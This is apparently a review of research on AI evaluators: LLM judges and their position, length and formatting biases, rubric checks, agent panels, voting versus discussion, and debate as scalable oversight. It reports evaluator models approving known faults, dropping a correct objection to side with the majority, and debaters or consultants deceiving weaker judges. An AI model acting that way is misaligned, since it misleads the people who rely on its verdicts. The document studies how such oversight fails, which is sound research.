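Besides running tests and comparing answers with a key, a program can inspect the result of an agent's work, for example by checking the database for a flight reservation the agent reports having made. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they may fail a valid solution that their author didn't foresee. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but the test counted this as a failure. Anthropic also warns against tests that require a script to be in a particular location when the task doesn't specify one. It recommends wording each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and writing a reference solution to confirm that the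 tests can be passed.

When answers vary in form, a model can compare them with a reference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 such evaluators, combining ten models with three levels of instruction detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each evaluator read 600 very difficult questions, an AI system's answers and the verified correct answers. On average, 96.5% of the verdicts were right, and less reasoning made no difference. But evaluators with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. More detailed instructions lowered the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough for the correction above. The 96.5% may also be too high, because the study took the majority's verdict as the ground truth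 whenever at least 90% of the evaluators agreed, as they did for 553 of the 600 answers. Any mistake that nearly all the evaluators shared would have counted as correct.

For the many tasks that have no reference answer, an evaluator can use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the reply addresses each of the customer's questions". *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide whether a response meets a single criterion. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on responses that meet the criterion and its accuracy on those that don't, so guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% on easy cases and 56% on hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model from Google, scored 83% on the hard cases. The hard cases were ones on which other models had disagreed, so these figures don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 85%,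 but Pan and colleagues had used o3 to help decide the correct labels.

A rubric can also distort the verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that listing some criteria lets an evaluator ignore everything else. Adding up points can reward a feature that is worthless without another, such as clear presentation of a wrong calculation.

Human experts provide the standard for the other two kinds of evaluator, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends frequently comparing rubric-based verdicts with the experts' verdicts.

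### Building an application with an evaluator

The application builder that Anthropic described in March 2026 had no reference answers to work from. It grew out of an experiment in web design, in which one agent made a page and another scored it on four criteria:

- *Design quality:* the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- *Originality:* the page shows deliberate choices. Template layouts and familiar signs of AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards, count against it.
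- *Craft:* the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- *Functionality:* users can understand the page and complete their tasks.

The developer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. To bring the evaluator's judgments closer to their own, they showed it examples with detailed scores. The agents went through 5 to 15 rounds of design and criticism, taking up to four hours.

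Scores generally rose from round to round, but the developer often preferred a middle version to the last one. The criteria also influenced the designs directly, because the agent making the pages could read them. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

For complete applications, Anthropic used three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It left the technical details open, because a mistake there could have spread through the whole application. A generator then wrote the program one feature at a time. Before each feature, it proposed what to build and how to test it, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The evaluator later tested what a user would see, the database, and the interfaces between the application's parts. The stage that covered a game's level editor had 27 test criteria.

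The developer asked for a program for making retro video games, first from a single agent and then from the full set-up. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but the characters in the game ignored the player's input, so its central feature didn't work. The full set-up planned 16 features and produced a game that the developer could play, although a character overlapped with a platform and a wall was too high to jump. The full set-up also cost over 20 times as much and had a planner as well as an evaluator. Because of these differences, and because there was only one request, the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

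The evaluator's later reviews are more direct evidence. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluation to the end. The system built a music production program in about four hours for $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button didn't capture any sound. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks at the edge of what the generator can do, but not on tasks the generator already handles reliably.

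In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, judged them unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. Correcting this leniency took several rounds, though Anthropic found it far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The developer compared its verdicts with their own, which in effect tested it on labelled cases, but they didn't turn the results into error rates.

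### Violations that disappear in a long list of rules

An evaluator may catch a violation when it checks one rule alone but miss it when it checks many rules together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a November 2026 Princeton study by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, tested this with 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

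A parent asks an AI system whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The system replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without telling the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this reply only against the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules at once. In another case, an AI system tells someone who is slightly drunk to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it checked this reply only against the rule on encouraging illegal behaviour, but with the full list it described the advice as "encouraging safe behavior".

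When the evaluators were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient with the full list. This inconsistency became more common as the number of rules grew in every model that Liao and colleagues tested. Instructing the evaluators to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules made them more consistent.

An inconsistent pair of verdicts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. It also shows that error rates measured on single rules may not hold for a list that contains the same rules. Checking one rule at a time may help, and Pan and colleagues also found that evaluators were more accurate when they judged one criterion at a time than a whole checklist. But 57 rules then require 57 checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and the errors are independent, together they will flag 44% of acceptable replies.

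This is a serious weakness, but Liao and colleagues were able to detect it by giving the same evaluator the same reply twice and changing only the list of rules. Developers can run the same test before they rely on an evaluator.

Some rules are too vague for such tests. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five models judged 5,000 real-world scenarios against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. When a rule has several reasonable readings, developers must choose one before they can measure an evaluator's errors.

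### Order, length and presentation

An evaluator that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this by swapping the answers and recording the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the original request. The remaining effect was 37% and 21% of verdicts for two older OpenAI models, and at most 6% for five models from 2026.

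Other evaluators still have strong position biases. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave models pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times, and the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no such bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These cost far less to run than the other 2026 evaluators, but all eight had a position bias, and swapping the order changed 24% of one model's verdicts.

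Developers can remove this bias by asking for a probability in both orders and averaging the two results, which takes twice the compute. Checking both orders also helps identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order agreed with the reference answer 47–51% of the time, about chance, compared with 60–69% for verdicts that stayed the same.

Length bias is harder to predict. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warned in its October 2026 guidance on auditing AI evaluators that they can favour longer answers. But Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 models tended to judge the better answer less favourably when it was padded with unnecessary text.

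*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found both tendencies among five slightly older models. On a scale from −1 (always preferring the shorter answer) to +1 (always preferring the longer one), Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. All five did much better when the shorter answer was missing part of its content, choosing the complete version in 88–100% of such cases. Developers therefore need to measure length bias for the model they use, and a general correction against long answers could make some evaluators worse.

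Soumik found a larger bias towards formatting. When shown the same content both as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested as evaluators also often turned against the better answer when it was rewritten in an emotional tone or given an invented citation. Some of this may be sound judgement, since the rewriting could have made the answer less clear and an implausible citation is a reason for doubt.

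A debate judge can have these biases too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI advocates argue legal cases before AI judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed many verdicts, and eight of the judges had a significant position bias. A developer can swap two finished answers without altering either, but in a live debate the second speaker can respond to the first. Reversing the order may therefore also change what the debaters argue, which makes the judge's bias harder to isolate.

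## Whether agreement among agents shows that an answer is right

Group discussion has no separate judge whose record a developer could check, so its users often have only the agents' agreement to go on.

How strongly agreement suggests that an answer is right depends on how the agents came to agree. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. All five are right with probability 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%. So on the few questions where they all agree, they are right about 88% of the time. Now suppose the agents talk until they all agree, and that talking doesn't change their average accuracy. They will then agree on every question and be right on 60% of them.

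### Why a vote can beat a discussion

If the five agents simply vote without talking, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The vote does better than any single agent because independent mistakes partly cancel out. With 25 such agents, it would be right 85% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five is right 32% of the time.

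*Debate or Vote* contains a theorem about what discussion adds to this. The theorem represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read and for its own.

An agent that is right 60% of the time might start with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one. It then reads five answers from agents like itself, of which three are right on average. Its expected belief in the right answer is then (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%. Five right answers would raise its belief to 80%, and only one would lower it to 40%, but the gains and losses balance on average. This makes the agent's belief a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

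A vote after one round of this discussion would be right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than an immediate vote. By then all five agents have read the same answers, so a bad first round misleads all of them.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when all the agents are alike. If they differ, a weak agent can gain by reading strong ones, while the strong ones lose. Even then, *Debate or Vote* proves that a measure of the group's collective belief has no tendency to rise or fall. More importantly, the theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one would give extra weight to right answers, so its expected belief in the right answer would rise.

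So it is an empirical question whether real models behave like the ones in the theorem. *Debate or Vote* tested groups of five identical agents on seven benchmarks. In the version shown here, every agent read all the others' answers:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
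| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The agents' individual accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but the results differed widely between tasks. On arithmetic, Qwen's immediate vote was right 99% of the time, but its vote after two rounds of discussion was right only 76% of the time. This drop accounts for the entire three-point gap between voting and discussion. On the other six benchmarks combined, the two methods were level, and discussion was ahead on medical and common-sense questions. For Llama, voting would still be about 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic.

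*Debate or Vote* also tested changes to how agents update their answers. Making agents keep a right answer once they had given it raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. This requires an answer key, so it only shows how much accuracy could be gained by protecting right answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, reached 75%, which was better than ordinary discussion but below the immediate vote.

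### How seven evaluators came to agree

The agents in a discussion can also be evaluators that review someone else's work. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied a panel of seven models from seven providers that voted on whether each of 600 short programs written by other models was correct. A full test suite determined the right answers. In the first round, the evaluators worked alone. In each of three later rounds, every evaluator read the other six's latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again.

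After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. Two further rounds raised the unanimous share to 99.3% but did not change accuracy.

These figures cover only 291 of the programs. Shu dropped a program if any evaluator's response had no readable verdict, which happened mostly on contested programs. The first vote was four to three on 28.5% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.4% of those that remained. Most of the early losses involved one evaluator, Doubao-Seed-1.6. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, but only 298 programs were usable throughout. The result is therefore solid for fairly easy programs but uncertain for hard ones, where a panel would be most useful.

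Shu then tested whether arguments had persuaded the evaluators. Starting from the same first-round votes, the panel voted again under four conditions, and 280 programs were usable in all of them:

| What each evaluator saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote, for comparison) | 43% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
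| The other evaluators' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Most of the convergence therefore needed no discussion. Evaluators changed about 10–12% of their verdicts in every condition, even when they had no other verdicts to read, but the others' verdicts affected the direction of the changes. In the real discussion, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority the evaluator had seen. When evaluators saw random verdicts instead, 89.5% of changes went towards the random majority.

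Adding reasons to the bare verdicts raised unanimity by only four percentage points. The effect may be small partly because the reasons were limited to 400 characters, which leaves little room for an argument about code. In at least one case, an evaluator found a real bug but gave up its objection without any argument against it, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

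After reading the other agents' real verdicts, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its own, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The models ranked in almost the same order when the verdicts they read were random. A developer could use made-up verdicts to find out which models are likely to follow other agents, although a model may also change many verdicts because its first ones were poor.

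Shu repeated the first round of discussion on 141 answers to mathematics problems. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous but wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### Test first, then let the evaluators talk

Developers can use disagreement among agents to decide which verdicts to check. In the first vote on the 291 programs, the majority was wrong 24 times, and the vote was split in 16 of those cases. After the last round, the majority was wrong 22 times, and the vote was unanimous each time. Shu concludes that discussion had removed a sign that a verdict might be wrong.

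For these programs, though, a split vote was only a weak sign that the majority was wrong. The majority was wrong on about 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. A close vote was a much better sign. Across the first votes on all 600 programs, the majority was wrong on 34.7% of the four-to-three splits and 14.5% of the rest.

Close votes are also the only ones that a single piece of evidence can overturn if it counts as one vote. If a developer replaces one of the seven votes with the result of a quick test, that result could reverse a four-to-three vote but not a five-to-two vote.

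Shu ran a fifth of the tests on each program and replaced each evaluator's vote in turn with the result, making 2,037 substitutions across the 291 programs. Before the discussion, eight substitutions changed the panel's decision, and all eight corrected an error. After one round of discussion, none changed it. The eight changes involved only two programs, so the benefit that discussion removed was very small. It might have been larger on the contested programs that dropped out. On the 98 close first votes in the full set, the test-based vote raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average, but with so few programs the true effect could be zero.

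Counting a test as one vote in seven also makes poor use of it. A program that fails part of the test suite fails the suite, so a developer can reject it however the evaluators vote. Passing is weaker evidence, because the program may still fail the tests that were not run. Shu tried letting the partial tests overrule the panel after the discussion. This changed three decisions, two of them incorrectly. In both of those cases, a faulty program must have passed the partial tests.

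Shu recommends verifying outputs before the evaluators see each other's verdicts or take a second look. Keeping the evaluators apart isn't enough, because a second look alone produced most of the agreement. A developer can still let them discuss, since discussion changes only the later votes, by saving the first votes and sending the cases where those were closest to a test or a person.

### When discussion recovers an answer that voting misses

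Voting throws away a right answer whenever only a minority gives it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the share of questions on which this happens *recoverable headroom*: at least one agent's first answer is right, but the majority's is wrong. Discussion can beat voting by recovering those answers. It can also lose answers that the vote had right. The gain over voting is therefore

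gain = H·R + N·I − V·L,

where

- H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of it that discussion recovers;
- N is the share of questions on which no agent was right at first, and I is how often discussion produces a right answer to them;
- V is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, and L is how often discussion spoils them.

For any method of reaching a final answer, the final score equals the number of questions the first vote got right, plus the wrong answers later corrected, minus the right answers later lost. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, four agents answered 300 exam questions from several subjects. Their first vote was right on 217. On another 35, at least one agent had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the remaining 48, no agent had it. After discussion, the agents got 16 of the 35 and two of the 48 right, but changed six of the 217 to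 wrong answers. The final score was 217 + 16 + 2 − 6 = 229, a gain of four percentage points.

An outvoted answer can win only if the agents give it credit for something other than the number of its supporters. Zhao and colleagues add credit for good reasoning to the counting model from *Debate or Vote*. In the earlier example, an agent with a 60% belief in the right answer stayed at 60% because, on average, 60% of the new counts supported it. If the agent also weighs the arguments, its belief rises when more than 60% of the credit it gives for reasoning goes to the right answer. When three agents support a wrong answer and one supports the right one, an agent with no prior preference will favor the right answer only if it gives that answer's reasoning more credit than the wrong answer's, by a margin worth more than two votes.

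Models do seem able to add such weight. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and removed every mention of the answers. Agents gave the right answer a higher probability after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one. This held for both models they tested, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on both sets of questions. The agents were therefore responding to the content of the reasoning, which the martingale theorem assumes they ignore.

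In a second test, agents read three messages that all supported the right answer, and their average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence of good judgement, because an agent that just copied the answer in the messages would have improved too.

The gain from ordinary discussion was smaller. Across four groups of agents and five benchmarks, the first vote was right 76.1% of the time. With a judge breaking ties, accuracy was 76.5% before discussion and 78.5% after three rounds, so discussion itself added about two percentage points. Over the full five rounds, the share of unanimous answers rose from 66% to 96%, so agreement grew far more than accuracy, as it did in Shu's panel.

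Recoverable headroom fell from 7.9 points to 2.2 after three rounds and to about one after five, because some of the right minority answers had won and others had disappeared. Later rounds therefore have fewer right answers left to recover, and accuracy did not improve after the third. OLMo-3-7B's results on one mathematics benchmark show that headroom alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. All four groups had between three and six points of headroom, yet they ended up less accurate than their first vote.

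A fair test of discussion against voting also has to give both the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared discussion with a vote among 20 independent answers from Qwen3-4B. Discussion averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%, but most of the difference came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which discussion scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, discussion led by an average of 0.8 points.

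Zhao and colleagues' results may conflict with *Debate or Vote* partly because of the models tested. In their tests, discussion barely helped Qwen2.5-3B, which is from the same generation as the Qwen model in *Debate or Vote*, but it did help the newer Qwen3-4B. This suggests that discussion helps more as agents get better at judging arguments. However, all of these models are small, so the results don't show how much the strongest current models would gain.

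Developers can also increase the room for improvement by choosing agents that are right on different questions. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of one model and selected four that complemented each other on practice questions. In repeated runs, such groups scored one to two points higher after discussion than groups using the unaltered model.

### Whether evaluators should confer

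Arithmetic problems and programs have right answers, so evidence can settle a discussion about them. Many evaluators instead grade qualities such as clarity, where the best available standard is the average human rating. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether discussion brings such grades closer to people's. Six models graded 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5. Each model first graded alone, then acted as two evaluators, one strict and one lenient, who read each other's scores and reasons for four rounds. The pair's final grade was the average of their two grades.

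The single evaluator's scores were closer to the human ratings than the pair's. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.64 points on the essays, compared with 0.94 for the pair, and 0.68 on the summaries, compared with 0.81. Its rankings of the texts were also closer to the human rankings.

Most of the error came from the strict role. On the essays, a strict evaluator working alone gave scores 0.75 points below the human average, while a lenient one scored only 0.09 points above it. Averaging their scores without discussion would have given a result about 0.33 points too low. After discussion, the pair's scores were 0.59 points too low, so the lenient evaluator had changed its scores more than the strict one had.

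Song and colleagues suspected that the evaluators were anchoring on each other's numbers, but hiding the numbers increased the average error. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a strict evaluator can point to a particular flaw, while a lenient one has no equally specific reply.

When both evaluators had the same neutral instructions, discussion did little harm. The error was 0.73 on the essays and 0.69 on the summaries, nearly the same as the single evaluator's. For Qwen3.5-27B, neutral discussion even reduced the error on both tasks. The study is therefore evidence against pairing a strict evaluator with a lenient one, but only weak evidence against discussion itself. A lenient evaluator working alone had a smaller error than the neutral one on both tasks, although its rankings were less like people's. People had rated most of these texts generously, which favours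 a lenient evaluator.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) reports a large gain from a different kind of panel, which chooses the better of two answers. Three advocates argue for each answer, and a judge scores the two cases. Five jurors, each with an assigned persona such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, then read the record and vote without talking to each other. On a set of conversational questions, the panel agreed with people 85.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single evaluator using the same model, GPT-4-Turbo. ChatEval, an earlier system in which evaluators with different personas discuss the answers, scored 78.2%.

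Harrasse and colleagues also measured the contributions of the jury and the personas. One juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single evaluator in the main comparison. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and adding personas raised this to 85.1%. The extra jurors and personas therefore account for the whole gain, leaving no measured benefit from the advocates' arguments. A vote among five jurors who have read only the two answers would settle whether the arguments help. The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, but only half a point on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

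A longer version of the system has one advocate for each answer, and the advocates reply to each other over several rounds. It scored 86.3%, an improvement of 1.2 points, but used about 50% more tokens, the pieces of text that models process and that largely determine the cost. This is slight evidence that longer argument helps, but the number of advocates also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

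*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that uses a panel of several different models. Each model first gives a verdict alone, with its confidence and reasons. If the models disagree, they discuss the output for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, a stronger model decides. The system stops as soon as all the models agree, which saves computation but means that it doesn't examine the agreed verdict any further.

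CollabEval's gains were small. In two tests with 1,000 pairs of answers each, it matched people's choices 60.2% and 51.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% and 50.5% for the best single evaluators. When grading summaries, it narrowly beat the single evaluators on relevance, coherence and fluency. But on factual consistency with the source article, Mistral Large alone gave the same score as people 55.9% of the time, and CollabEval only 48.2%. A third round of discussion lowered accuracy on relevance by a point.

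It is also unclear what produced the gains CollabEval did have. Qian and colleagues did not compare it with a simple vote among the same models. They also did not test Claude Sonnet 3.5, the stronger model that settled disagreements, as a single evaluator, so it might have done as well alone. They found that evaluators who shared their views cooperatively were more accurate than evaluators told to debate competitively, but this compares instructions and does not test judged debate.

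| Study | Single evaluator | Panel | Extra cost of the panel | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, error on essays | 0.64 | 0.94 (strict and lenient), 0.73 (both neutral) | Ten responses instead of one | The average of two neutral evaluators who don't confer |
| Harrasse and colleagues, agreement with people | 72.5% | 85.1% | 3.6 times as many tokens | Five jurors who read no arguments |
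| Qian and colleagues, agreement with people | 59.7% and 50.5% | 60.2% and 51.5% | About 1.5 rounds with several models | A vote among the same models, and the final judge alone |

The best-supported use for extra evaluators is to collect separate verdicts and combine them. The benefit depends on the evaluators making different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. Discussion takes more resources, so it is worth adding only if it produces better verdicts than combining separate ones, and none of these three studies compared the two.

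### When a program can supply the answer

For some tasks, developers can label test questions without relying on agreement among models. A common way to label new questions is to accept the answer that several models agree on. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeRA* that agreement is least reliable on the hardest questions, which are also the most expensive for people to label. In their system, a model turns an existing mathematics problem into a template with changeable values and a program that computes the answer. The program can then label as many new versions as needed.

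On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 16 leading models averaged 84.5%. Their average fell to 70.3% on versions of the problems with changed values and wording, and every model did worse. In the examples Cheng and colleagues describe, a model reused part of the original solution where it no longer applied. Several models familiar with the same problem could make that mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

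A computed answer can still answer the wrong question, for example if the problem's wording is ambiguous. This risk is greatest when the system makes a problem harder by changing the calculation, because there is then no known answer to compare with. Cheng and colleagues added a check in which a single model judged the program's answer twice and altered answers three times. They accepted a problem if at least four of the five verdicts were right. On 50 trial problems, this rule led to one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five to be right removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to 14.

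Human experts then solved the harder problems themselves and accepted 75% of them at first and 95% after repairs. For problems where only the values and wording were new, the program first had to reproduce the original problem's known answer. Experts accepted all 209 of the new versions they checked.

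## Whether arguments from an opponent help a weaker judge

Researchers test whether debate helps a weaker judge by choosing questions with known answers and a judge who is worse at them than the debaters, then comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the arguments. In most of these experiments the debaters have not been trained to win, so the results show how the arguments affect accuracy before either side has learned what persuades the judge.

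An experimenter can make the judge weaker by withholding information that the debaters have, or by choosing a less capable judge who sees everything the debaters see. Debate has done much better when the judge lacked information.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. The judge had not read the story and had to choose between two answers. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer. They could quote short passages, which the judge's screen marked as genuine. After each round the judge could give a verdict or continue with a small deduction in points.

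In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where a single expert defended an answer that was wrong half the time. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In debate, 46% of the errors came from the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, so more skilled debaters should make fewer of them. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving a judge or at arguing with an opponent.

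Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were clearly more accurate after a debate between models. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% unaided. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% unaided and 76% after a consultancy.

A judge who has not read the story is close to guessing, and one genuine quotation may settle the question. Debate gives each side a reason to produce the quotation that the other leaves out. This would be valuable when an AI system has read far more documents than a person could. But supplying missing evidence doesn't show that debate helps a judge weigh evidence they can already see. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrank in earlier experiments when the judge could read the passage too.

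### Debates in which the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The judges were weaker models than the debaters, and on most tasks they saw everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises how debate compared with a judge answering alone. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate added little, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

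A win for debate over consultancy must be interpreted with care because it depends on how the consultant gets its answer. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst that could happen if developers trained a model to convince people. A judge who believes whatever the consultant says would then be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer. If that answer is right 74% of the time, the same judge is also right 74% of the time, so debate needs much higher accuracy to beat consultancy. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for a system that normally tries to answer correctly, while assigned answers are closer to a system that sometimes tries to deceive.

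When debaters choose their own answers, both may be wrong. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) found that a judge can then do worse with debate than with no arguments. In their tests on programming tasks and visual puzzles, GPT-5-nano judged the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than open consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers worked as well as debate or better in nearly every case.

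The damage was greatest when two GPT-5-mini debaters each submitted a program. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs with no arguments, 39% after two separate consultancies, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Debates over assigned answers can't reveal this weakness, because one of the two answers is always correct.

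### Five pairs of models

In May 2026 the same two researchers, now with Goyal, reported better results from a format in which a proposer gives one answer and a critic can either dispute it or agree. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge came from the same family of models as the debaters but was worse at the tasks. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

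Judges in this experiment tended to accept too much, so plain accuracy would have flattered them. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For the verdict "correct", let P be the share of accepted answers that are correct, and R the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

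The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100, according to what the judge read:

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
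| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Full debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. For the larger Qwen pair, simpler instructions helped the judge do better under consultancy and halved the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

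More computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On code, a second independent consultant did not close the gap for the larger Qwen pair, because it supplied more advocacy but no independent check.

Where debate helped, most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly level. On the puzzles, for example, the critic could point to a grid that broke the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it rejected too many correct answers without debate, so the largest change was that it accepted more of them.

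### A better critic and a judge that checks

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging 76–91% of solutions correctly. That advantage did not predict where debate would help, since the two pairs that gained nothing also had it. Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor in how far the critic's macro-F1 exceeded that of the judge reading the answer alone. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairs that gained. In the two that didn't, it was slightly behind (gpt-oss) or ahead by only 0.7 points (the smaller Qwen pair).

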